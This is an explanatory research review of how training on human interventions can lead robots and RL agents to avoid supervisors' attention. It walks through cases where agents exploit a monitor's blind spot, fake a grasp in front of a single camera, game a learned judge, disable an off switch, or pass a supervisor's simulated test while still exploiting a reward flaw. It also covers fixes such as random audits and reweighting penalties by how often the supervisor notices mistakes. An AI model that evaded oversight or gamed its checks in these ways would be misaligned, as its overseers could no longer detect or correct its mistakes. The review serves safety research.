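A supervisor can also see a mistake coming and do nothing. In a test-track experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 people supervised a car that drove itself without error for 30 minutes. They knew it couldn't handle every obstacle and that they had to intervene when necessary. Then the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds away. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 people crashed while looking at the obstacle.

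*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same drives second by second. The drivers who crashed were slower to show surprise, steer and brake, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. Almost all of those who crashed had expected the car to act, and all reported high trust in its ability to deal with the obstacle. They gave that rating after the event, so the crash may have influenced it.

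This need not contradict the finding that people are stricter with a competent robot. That robot would have failed in a quarter of its attempts, often enough to keep people alert, while the drivers had gone half an hour without seeing the car fail.

Dixit and colleagues found that test drivers reacted more slowly as their company's cars covered more miles, but the correlations were weak (0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz). Drivers also took over on their own initiative more often in months when the system failed more often. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to lower trust, although difficult roads could cause both the failures and the takeovers.

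Misplaced trust is especially damaging when the penalty is based only on interventions, because serious errors can go unpenalized even when they happen in plain view. Under RLIF's rewards, hitting the obstacle while the driver watched without intervening would score 0, the same as driving around it.

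## When does training teach a robot to avoid the supervisor's attention?

For an intervention to happen, the robot has to make a mistake, and the supervisor has to notice it and act. Leaving needless interventions aside for now,

P(intervention) = P(mistake) × P(supervisor notices and acts, given a mistake)

The second factor is the noticing rate. Drivers who see an obstacle but wait for the car to react lower this rate just as much as drivers who look away. An intervention penalty shrinks when either factor shrinks. RLIF's reward depends only on whether the supervisor intervened, so its critic can't distinguish a robot that makes fewer mistakes from one whose mistakes are harder to see.

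### Working behind the shelf

Suppose a robot that puts away cups can work in full view of its supervisor or behind a shelf. In full view, 2% of its actions are mistakes, and the supervisor catches 90% of them. Behind the shelf the robot has less room, so 10% of its actions are mistakes, and the supervisor catches only 10% of them. The supervisor therefore intervenes on 1.8% of the robot's actions in full view (0.02 × 0.9) and 1% behind the shelf (0.10 × 0.1).

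| Per 1,000 actions | In full view | Behind the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 20 | 100 |
| Mistakes the supervisor catches | 18 | 10 |
| Mistakes the supervisor misses | 2 | 90 |

With a penalty of −1 per intervention, the robot is penalised 44% less when it works behind the shelf, although it makes five times as many mistakes there. Training therefore favours working behind the shelf, and would do so as long as the supervisor caught fewer than 18% of the mistakes made there.

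For this to happen, the critic only has to learn that actions behind the shelf are followed by fewer penalties. The robot does not need to represent a supervisor or an intention to hide.

### What has to be true first

Attention avoidance depends on four conditions. First, the chance that the supervisor notices a mistake has to depend on what the robot does or when it does it. The robot may be able to block the supervisor's view, or the supervisor's attention may come and go, so that a mistake carries a lower expected penalty at some moments than at others. If the supervisor misses every kind of mistake equally often, the robot can lower the penalty only by making fewer mistakes or avoiding the task.

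The robot must also observe something that predicts whether the supervisor will notice. If the camera never moves, the position of the robot's own arm is enough, even if the robot can't see the supervisor's face or gaze.

To learn to avoid the supervisor's attention, the robot has to try the hidden option often enough during exploration to distinguish the difference from noise. In the shelf example, it would need roughly 1,700 actions in each place before the gap between 0.018 and 0.010 exceeded twice its standard error. A robot that starts from demonstrations recorded in full view may never go behind the shelf.

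Finally, the robot learns to avoid attention only if no other signal penalizes hidden mistakes enough to prevent it. Suppose each mistake, seen or unseen, also reduces the robot's task reward by c, for example because a broken cup doesn't count as put away. With an intervention penalty of p, the average loss per action is 0.018p + 0.02c in view and 0.010p + 0.10c behind the shelf. The robot does better behind the shelf only if p is more than ten times c. RLIF has no task reward, so c is 0 and any intervention penalty makes working behind the shelf better for the robot.

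### The bird in the corner

The experiment that comes closest to meeting these conditions used video games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the supervisor would find unacceptable even at the start of training. In their method, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), the agent proposes an action at every step. If the human supervisor considers it catastrophic, they send a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward.

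Nobody can watch tens of millions of frames, so the human stops after about 4.5 hours. By then the program has stored each situation and proposed action, with a label for whether the human blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learns to reproduce these labels. It then blocks and penalises actions for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even though this caused some needless blocks.

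In each of three Atari games, one outcome counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. Agents with oversight played both games well and had no catastrophes, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

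In Road Runner, a bird flees from a coyote, and the catastrophe to prevent was losing a life on level 1. Reinforcement learning agents tend to learn to die there, because a well-timed death makes the bird repeat part of level 1, where it earns more points than it would on level 2, which takes a long time to master. The Blocker prevented most of these deaths at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. In videos, the bird ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote.

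The Blocker presumably failed because a bird in that position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Random exploration eventually produced a death that the Blocker let through. That death brought extra points without a penalty, so training reinforced the behavior without the agent having to work out the Blocker's weakness.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker, then retrained it. The death rate, which was one in 200 frames without oversight, fell from one in 500 to one in 10,000. So part of the Blocker's weakness came from human labelling mistakes. In a three-page version of the work, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) reported only Pong and Space Invaders.

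Road Runner meets the first three conditions: the Blocker was weaker in one part of the screen, the agent could see where the bird was, and training was long enough for it to get there. The fourth condition was more than met, since the score rewarded the mistake. The case is therefore less typical than it looks, because without the extra points the agent would have had no reason to die anywhere, and the penalty only affected which deaths were worthwhile. The Blocker was also a fixed program, whereas a person might have noticed the bird standing in a corner and started blocking it.

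Penalties alone were also unreliable in the same experiments. Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that were penalised but not blocked, and these agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because an agent that avoids the forbidden zone is no longer penalised there, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. One trained network's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions when learning was switched off and it always took its preferred action. A supervisor who relaxes because a mistake has become rare may therefore fail to notice when it comes back.

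### Behaving well only when watched

In Road Runner, the noticing rate varied with the bird's position. It can also vary with time, because supervisors leave the room. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains a minimal test of this. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The shorter route crosses a yellow tile, where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there.

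Leike and colleagues trained an on-policy method, A2C, and an off-policy method, Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was absent, but they behaved differently in the paper's off-switch test.

The agents learned the behavior that the reward favored, as Leike and colleagues expected. The designers wanted them to stay off the tile at all times, but the reward reflected this in only half of the episodes. The test therefore confirms that ordinary learning methods will follow such an incentive when the cue is plainly visible. It doesn't show how often real robots get such a clear cue, although a home robot whose camera can see an empty chair may have one.

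Without the cue, the agents would have had to treat all episodes alike. Stepping on the tile would lose them 15 points on average, so a detour of up to 14 extra steps would be worth taking. Leike and colleagues suggest creating this effect on purpose by inspecting at random times that the agent can't predict. They also suggest an extra penalty that grows with the mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other, and it is zero if the agent acts the same way whether or not the supervisor is there.

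### Looking right from one camera

A robot can also evade a supervisor who is paying full attention. The best-known example comes from training with ratings, where nobody intervenes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. They trained a neural network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for training the policy.

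According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behavior to the single viewpoint from which people watched.

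The two factors apply here too. The robot failed as often as before, but people recognised fewer of its failures. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training keeps a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward. That works when people can see the error, but with the gripper, new comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* about ratings from people who see only part of what happened. They assume that people rate an attempt by the average value of everything they believe could have produced what they saw. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, a failed one 0, and people believe that 80% of the attempts that look like a grasp are real. A real grasp and a perfect imitation will then both score 0.8, so the robot gains nothing by learning the real one.

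Training on such ratings rewards policies for how good they look. Lang and colleagues show that if the best-looking policy isn't truly the best, it must differ from the one that is in at least one of two ways. People may overrate it more, as with the gripper, or it may sacrifice some real performance to avoid being underrated, like a robot that wastes time holding every cup up to the camera. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view, and it covers comparisons between attempts, so it doesn't directly apply to interventions.

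The gripper existed only in simulation. OpenAI describes its robotics tests as simulated, and Lang and colleagues also describe the robot hand as simulated. The abstract of *AI Finds A Way* could suggest a real robot because it mentions systems bypassing human oversight on "physical manipulation tasks".

In the newest hardware evidence, the judge is a program. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that estimates from camera frames and a written instruction whether a robot has succeeded. Robometer distinguished most failures from successes, but it often gave high scores when the arm opened the upper drawer instead.

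After training, Luo, Xu and colleagues ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each type of training:

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The success rate rose under both rewards, so developers who tracked only that number would have seen steady progress. The wrong-drawer rate nearly tripled under Robometer's scores and hardly changed under the true reward. The difference between 24.2% and 10.0% is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points, but the simulated runs showed the same pattern.

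Their explanation also applies to the shelf. An outcome becomes more frequent in training if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer could become more frequent without scoring better than opening the right one, because it scored better than the many attempts in which the arm achieved nothing, which scored very low. A robot can likewise make more hidden mistakes while it is also learning to do more of the task properly, because hidden mistakes and correct work both replace mistakes that the supervisor catches.

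### Gaps that training leaves alone and gaps that it exploits

Every supervisor misses some mistakes, so a missed mistake alone isn't evidence that a robot has learned to avoid the supervisor's attention. The lunar lander's crashes came from an accidental gap in supervision, because the stop rule covered only horizontal movement. The lander that stayed in the air was avoiding the task, but the supervisor could see it doing so.

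A robot has learned to avoid the supervisor's attention only if training moved its mistakes to places where the supervisor is less likely to notice them. Neither a falling intervention rate nor a list of missed mistakes can show this. Developers would need to know how often the robot makes mistakes and how often the supervisor notices them, both before and after training. They would also need a comparison, such as training one robot with the shelf in place and another with an extra camera behind the shelf. If only the first robot moves its work behind the shelf, the difference in how likely the supervisor is to notice mistakes there is probably the cause.

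*CriticHack* comes close to such a test because only the reward differed. It shows that training can make the errors a judge misses more common, and that these errors persist on a physical arm. But the arm opened the wrong drawer in plain view of the camera, and a program misjudged the result. No person was watching, and nobody penalised interventions.

There appears to be no documented case of a physical robot that learned to hide from a human supervisor because of an intervention penalty. In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) trained a physical boat and a drone to look compliant when checked, but this was the explicit goal of the training.

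The lack of cases is only weakly reassuring, partly because few experiments could have produced one. RLIF's physical arm took at most 12,000 actions while learning the peg task, whereas the Road Runner agent needed 16 million frames to find its corner. The arm also worked in a small area that the operator could see. And unless researchers count the mistakes the supervisor misses, a robot that had learned to avoid attention would look like a success. Training in simulation removes the limit on practice time, and *CriticHack* shows that what a policy learns there can carry over to a real robot.

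### A robot that is more careful when alone

Knowing whether someone is watching can also make a robot safer. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) had a robot push a cup to a target at the edge of a table. A teacher pressed a "Good" or "Bad" button after each push. While the teacher was watching, the robot chose at random between trying an action the teacher had not yet seen and repeating one the teacher had approved. While the teacher was away, it kept to approved actions if it had any for the current position. The designers fixed the periods of attention in advance, so the robot didn't have to detect them.

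In a simulation where a program acted as the teacher for 20 of the 100 attempts, the robot collected 44% more total reward during learning than one that ignored the teacher's attention. The advantage shrank to 6% when the teacher was always watching, which is expected if most of the benefit comes from how the robot behaves when alone.

The physical test was less conclusive. The analysis included ten participants, who each watched the robot for most of 20 attempts and sat behind a curtain for the rest. The robot that took attention into account earned slightly more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.79). When Kessler Faulkner and colleagues continued the training in simulation from where each participant had stopped, the gap was larger but still not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

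This robot had the same kind of information as the agents that cheated in the absent-supervisor test. One reason it behaved differently is that its designers wrote the rule for what to do when alone, so it didn't learn that rule from penalties. An action also needed positive feedback to enter the approved set, so the teacher's silence didn't count as approval. The robot also lost 125 points for pushing the cup off the table, whether or not anyone saw it happen.

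It would still do badly under the mutual-information penalty that Leike and colleagues suggest, because it deliberately acts differently when watched. The penalty would discourage useful caution as well as cheating. A better target is the mistake rate, which should be no higher when nobody is watching.

A follow-up paper, *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019), let the robot ask for attention when it had not yet learned an approved action. Twelve people taught it to sort cups while copying words by hand. They copied 77.5% more words than with the earlier method, and the robot did no worse with about half as much feedback.

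The follow-up also points out that earlier methods treated a lack of feedback the same way whether the teacher was absent or had chosen not to react. RLIF has this problem because its reward is 0 in both cases. A program that logs when the supervisor is present could leave the unwatched steps out of the penalty calculation, so the robot would no longer get a perfect score for them. This wouldn't help with the shelf, where the supervisor is present but can't see much.

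### Correcting for what the supervisor misses

If developers know the noticing rate, they can undo the advantage of the shelf by dividing the intervention rate by it:

- in full view: 0.018 / 0.9 = 0.02;
- behind the shelf: 0.010 / 0.1 = 0.10.

These are the true mistake rates. Multiplying each penalty by the same factor makes the equivalent correction in training. An intervention in full view then carries a penalty of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and an intervention behind the shelf carries a penalty of 10. The average penalty per action is now 0.02 in view and 0.10 behind the shelf, so the robot scores better by working in full view.

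Counting the supervisor's interventions isn't enough to measure the noticing rate, because 10 interventions per 1,000 actions could mean that the robot made 10 mistakes and the supervisor caught them all, or that it made 100 and the supervisor missed 90. Measuring the rate requires checking a random sample of the robot's actions thoroughly, for example with a second camera or by inspecting the cups afterwards. If a check of 1,000 actions behind the shelf turns up 100 mistakes, and the supervisor caught 10 of them, the noticing rate there is about 10%.

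Audits can also change the incentive directly. Suppose auditors check a share a of all actions, find every mistake among them, and impose the usual penalty for those the supervisor missed. The chance of a penalty per action becomes 0.02 × (0.9 + 0.1a) in view and 0.10 × (0.1 + 0.9a) behind the shelf. The two are equal when a is 1/11, so auditing a little more than 9% of actions would make full view the better choice without reweighting. The robot must not be able to tell which actions the auditors will check. Otherwise it can learn to be careful only on those actions, as in the absent-supervisor test.

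Reweighting makes learning noisy because it relies on large, rare penalties. In 1,000 actions behind the shelf, the supervisor would intervene about 10 times, give or take 3, so the estimated mistake rate could easily be 7% or 13%. At a noticing rate of 0.1%, most runs of 1,000 actions would produce no penalty at all, and an occasional run would produce a penalty of 1,000.

Needless interventions also distort the result, and people make more of them with competent robots. If the supervisor interrupts a share f of the good actions, m is the mistake rate and q the noticing rate, the intervention rate is i = mq + (1 − m)f. Solving for the mistake rate gives

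m = (i − f) / (q − f)

With f at 0.5%, the intervention rate behind the shelf is 1.45%. Dividing this by 0.1 gives a mistake rate of 14.5%, while the full formula gives the correct 10%. Auditors can estimate both f and q if they also review interrupted actions and judge whether they would have been mistakes.

The noticing rate also changes as supervisors tire and as the robot moves. Suppose the supervisor catches only 1% of mistakes in one corner behind the shelf, but the developers still use the average of 10% for the whole area. A robot with an actual mistake rate of 10% that makes all its mistakes in that corner will have an apparent mistake rate of 0.10 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 1%, which looks better than working in full view. The developers therefore have to update the audits as the robot's behaviour changes. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) takes this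 approach to a related problem, that a policy can fool a learned success detector by reaching situations unlike those in the detector's training data. Covering every possible failure in advance is impractical, so the method asks the user about a modest number of situations during training.

Auditing takes more human time as mistakes become rarer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as the time per label, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Random audits of a nearly competent robot have the same problem, although auditors can save time by checking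 more often where they expect trouble, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling.

The correction fails where nobody ever checks, because the noticing rate and the intervention rate are both zero, and 0/0 is compatible with any number of mistakes. Lang and colleagues find a similar limit for ratings. Modelling what people can and can't see sometimes recovers the true reward, but other times several different rewards fit all the feedback equally well, and choosing the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily bad results. If a real grasp and a fake one look identical on camera, reweighting the ratings won't separate them. People need a different view, like the one the white lines provided in the gripper's case.

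## Does the learning algorithm decide whether a robot avoids interventions?

Whether a robot learns to avoid interventions depends on how its learning algorithm uses the data from them. An intervention can change what the robot learns even without a penalty, because the supervisor replaces the robot's action with another one and the result goes into the training data.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes now yields only 0.5 on average, so the robot does better by staying indoors. The reward was right for the task and the person only wanted to protect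 the robot, but together they lead the robot to avoid the more important job.

Their solution is to treat an intervention as a temporary change to the robot's own policy and not as a feature of the warehouse:

π_θ(a|s) = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

Here π is the robot's normal policy and π_INT is the behaviour that the supervisor imposes, such as stopping. I(s), a number from 0 to 1, is a rule built into the robot for when to give up control, for example at the edge of a cliff or after a stop signal from the supervisor. θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how reliably the robot follows that rule. Their product is the probability that the robot switches to π_INT once someone has pressed the stop button. HG-DAgger's rollout policy has the same form, with a switch in place of the probabilities. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, after any number of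 interventions, it ends up acting as if there would never be another one, so it neither avoids interventions nor seeks them.

### Which next action the algorithm assumes

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for every action in every state. When the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, both algorithms move Q(s, a) towards a target:

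- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action in the next state.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a_next), where a_next is the action that the robot really carries out next, even if the supervisor imposed it.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this difference with a robot that has two states. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the robot where it is, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, action a earns 1 again, but an intervention forces the robot to take action b, which earns 0 there. With γ = 0.5 and no interventions, always choosing a has a value of 2 and always choosing b has a value of 1.8. If the supervisor intervenes in the second state at least half the time, the value of choosing a falls to 1.75 or less, which is below the value of always choosing b.

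A robot trained with Sarsa therefore settles on b and stays out of the state where interventions happen. Q-learning's target always uses the value of the best action in the second state, so its estimate for a remains 2 and the robot keeps going there. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the limit and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible too if its target uses a next action drawn from the robot's own policy, whatever the supervisor made the robot do.

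Being on-policy does not by itself make a learner avoid interventions. Sarsa is on-policy and avoids them, but the corrected Sarsa is also on-policy and ignores them, as off-policy Q-learning does.

### A model of modified actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to many other ways of changing an agent's actions. It adds one function to the usual description of a task: P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s if its policy is π. This probability may depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests how the agent would behave in other states before allowing it to act.

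When a robot always executes the action it chooses, the common training objectives all lead to the same optimal behaviour. Langlois and Everitt prove that this is no longer true when the chosen action can be modified before it is executed.

| What training optimises | Example | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward actually collected | Evolution strategies | Takes all of them into account |
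| Value, assuming the best next action | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Value, assuming the policy's own next action | Virtual Sarsa, the corrected version | Ignores them |
| Value, using the next action carried out | Ordinary Sarsa | Takes later ones into account but ignores the current one |

An agent can avoid having its actions modified in two ways. It can move to states where modifications are rarer, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Or it can change its policy so that it doesn't trigger modifications, for example by looking harmless when tested. Training on total reward can favour both. Ordinary Sarsa can learn only the first, because it chooses its current action as if nobody will change that action.

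### A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation

To show these differences, Langlois and Everitt built a small task in which an agent first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other place 10% of the time. In simulation, the agent earns 0 points for completing the job properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 for completing the job properly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. It loses 3 points if it aborts.

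Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort. Every algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs:

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
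| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the other place. An agent that always completed the job properly and chose reality would average 1.8.

When the supervisor forces an abort, Q-learning records the −3 under "abort", the action the agent carried out. Its estimate of the reward for exploiting the flaw in reality stays at 3. The agent has occasionally earned that reward, because random exploration sometimes makes the simulated agent do something else, and the supervisor then lets the real agent proceed. When Q-learning evaluates the first choice, it assumes the agent will get those 3 points in reality, so the agent keeps choosing reality and the supervisor keeps stopping it. Virtual Sarsa does the same.

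Ordinary Sarsa evaluates the first choice using the forced abort, so it learns to choose the simulation. If the agent still ends up in reality, it tries to exploit the flaw because it estimates the value of doing so at 3 and the value of the alternative at 2.

Evolution strategies generate many variations of a whole policy and favour those that collect the most reward. They needed far more training data but found the policy with the highest reward. The agent gives up 1 point in simulation, where it rarely ends up, and can then exploit the flaw in reality without being stopped. This is attention avoidance, because the agent passes the supervisor's test but still misbehaves. Langlois and Everitt prefer the results of Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, even though those agents collect the least reward, because their repeated aborts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

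### The off-switch gridworld

Before this work, Leike and colleagues had included an off-switch test in their gridworlds. The agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can prevent this by first taking a detour to step on a button. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12.

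An agent that reaches the goal therefore scores 42 by the direct route and 38 via the button. But on the direct route it gets stuck half the time and scores −100, so its average is −29. An agent that maximises the reward it actually collects should press the button, while one that ignores interventions should take the direct route because it is 4 steps shorter.

A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a version of Q-learning with neural networks, did not, but this required changing the program to record the action the agent was forced to take ("up") instead of the one it had chosen ("left"). If the program records "left", moving left appears to fail often on that tile, and the agent can learn to avoid the intervention as it would any other feature of the corridor.

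Langlois and Everitt repeated the test with a slightly altered grid. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa or evolution strategies did. The result for virtual Sarsa was the least stable, because some runs switched back and forth between the two routes during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this switching to the fixed learning rate.

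An agent can also pass the test by accident. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that one model, in a text version of the grid, walked onto the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

Ignoring modified actions has a drawback. In another gridworld, drinking a flask of whisky on the agent's path earns it 5 points but makes 90% of its later actions random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that pressed the button avoided it. A robot that ignores a supervisor's overrides may likewise ignore the risk of damaging its own motors. Designers can sometimes treat the two cases differently by recording the executed action for overrides and the intended action for damage.

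### How a penalty removes the indifference

These results assume that the reward does not depend on the intervention. Orseau and Armstrong start from a reward function that is correct for the task, and in Langlois and Everitt's model, the reward depends only on the state and the action carried out. Many methods for training robots on interventions deliberately break this assumption.

Suppose that after the robot takes action a in state s, the supervisor intervenes with probability φ(s, a), and the program subtracts a penalty c from the reward for that step. The average reward for the step changes from R(s, a) to

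R(s, a) − c · φ(s, a)

For RLIF's rewards, with no task reward and a penalty of 1, this is −φ(s, a), as Pronovost and colleagues note for their own method, which uses the same labels. Q-learning still converges to the best policy for the reward it receives, but that reward now includes the chance of an intervention. It therefore takes the penalty into account, though it still ignores what the supervisor will make the robot do.

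The off-switch task shows how large the penalty has to be. The calculation below is a derivation from the convergence theorem, not a published result. Assume that the program charges the penalty once, to the agent's own step onto the interruption tile. Q-learning then values the two routes as follows, leaving out discounting:

- direct route: 42 − 0.5c;
- route via the button: 38.

Pressing the button is the better choice when 0.5c > 4, or c > 8. With a penalty of 5, the direct route is worth 39.5 and the agent does not press the button. With a penalty of 10, the direct route is worth 37 and the agent disables the off switch. In general, if the detour adds k steps at a loss of 1 point each, disabling the switch is better when 0.5c > k. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises from 8 to about 11, mainly because the detour also delays the 50 points at the goal.

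RLIF learns off-policy but still creates this incentive, because it assigns the −1 to the robot's own step before the intervention. A detour also doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so k is 0, and even a tiny penalty for interventions would make the button worth pressing if the robot could find it.

Which action a penalty is assigned to matters more than the penalty's size. The simulation task assigns the −3 to the forced abort, so Q-learning never counts it against exploiting the flaw, even though it looks like a penalty for being caught. HACO assigns its cost to the action the agent proposed.

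Treating the intervention as the end of the episode can have a similar effect without any explicit penalty, as in the lunar-lander test by Pronovost and colleagues. Suppose an agent that gets stuck on the tile stops collecting rewards, and the learner counts nothing after that point. The direct route then gives 42 points half the time and a small loss the other half, or about 20 on average. The route via the button gives 38, so a Q-learning agent would press the button.

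One possible countermeasure is a penalty for disabling the switch, which Leike and colleagues say people could teach the agent. If the robot loses b points for pressing the button, pressing it is worthwhile only when 0.5c > 4 + b. The penalty works for a button the designers know about, but doesn't cover other ways of preventing interventions, such as working where the supervisor can't see.

Designers may add a penalty simply because it improves learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared ways of training agents when a safety program changes their actions. Subtracting a penalty for each changed action worked best overall, and the paper recommends it where possible. It warns that the penalty may need careful tuning and can fail completely if the agent finds a way to exploit the reward. Recording the safe action instead, which Q-learning needs in order to be indifferent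 to interventions, helped with some safety programs and hurt with others, and the paper advises doing so only with off-policy methods.

### Policy gradients and whole-episode return

Policy-gradient methods such as A2C adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to higher rewards than expected. After an agent walks down the corridor in the off-switch task, those rewards include the losses that build up on the interruption tile, so training can favour pressing the button even without an added penalty. Langlois and Everitt's classification would group a method that truly maximised the return of whole episodes with evolution strategies. An agent trained by such a method would have a reason to avoid the supervisor and to look harmless when tested.

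Real policy-gradient methods may not fit this description exactly, because their formulas usually assume that the executed actions came from the policy. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, one of the simplest such methods, on a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. A program tended to carry out whichever actions the policy made unlikely, so the best strategy was to choose the worst action most of the time. Evolution strategies found such a strategy and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices about equally between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, so it neither maximised the reward nor behaved like the algorithms that ignore modifications. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise explanation to future work.

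*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses another version of the policy gradient, in which only the steps where the agent chose its own action change the policy. The policy can therefore remain unreliable in states where interventions are common. Training can still discourage the earlier steps that led to an intervention, because their returns include the rewards received during it.

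### Between the proofs and a real robot

The convergence proofs apply to algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, and they require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always blocks a dangerous action prevents this, so the agent never learns what the action leads to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot disobey some interventions, with a probability that shrinks over time. One schedule they prove sufficient limits the probability of obeying at step t to θ = 1 − c′/log t, where c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interventions after a million steps, even where I(s) is 1. A smaller c′ reduces this share but also slows exploration. Even rare disobedience may be unacceptable near a cliff or a person.

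Robots also use neural networks, which estimate values for states they have never visited. Rainbow's result shows that an agent can remain indifferent when it uses a neural network, at least on a small grid. But Leike and colleagues had switched off one of Rainbow's usual features, which adds up the rewards from several consecutive steps before using the estimate of future value. Those rewards depend on the actions the agent carried out, so the method becomes partly on-policy. With sums over three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A designer could therefore weaken the indifference by changing a setting meant to speed up learning.

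Even if training ignores interventions, the robot may behave worse after one. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extended the modified-action model to simulated drones that can't observe all the surrounding traffic. Their policies keep a memory of past observations. During an override, this memory filled with the results of manoeuvres the policy didn't choose, and the risk of collision increased after the drone regained control. The best design that gave the policy information about the override had 74% fewer collisions after interventions than the standard design, and flew just as well when nobody intervened.

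## What can be added so that the robot learns the task and not only to avoid intervention?

An intervention penalty trains a robot to avoid being stopped, even if it never finishes the task. Researchers have added a training signal for the task itself from several sources, including the robot's prior policy, a record of which attempts succeeded, and the human's corrections. Some of the resulting methods keep the penalty, some limit what it can change, and others drop it or replace it with a bonus.

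### Staying close to the prior policy

After their geometric analysis of intervention avoidance, Pronovost and colleagues propose Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It keeps RLIF's penalty and adds a second one for departing from the prior policy π₀, which the robot has usually learned from demonstrations. The new policy π maximises the average of

Σ γᵗ [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

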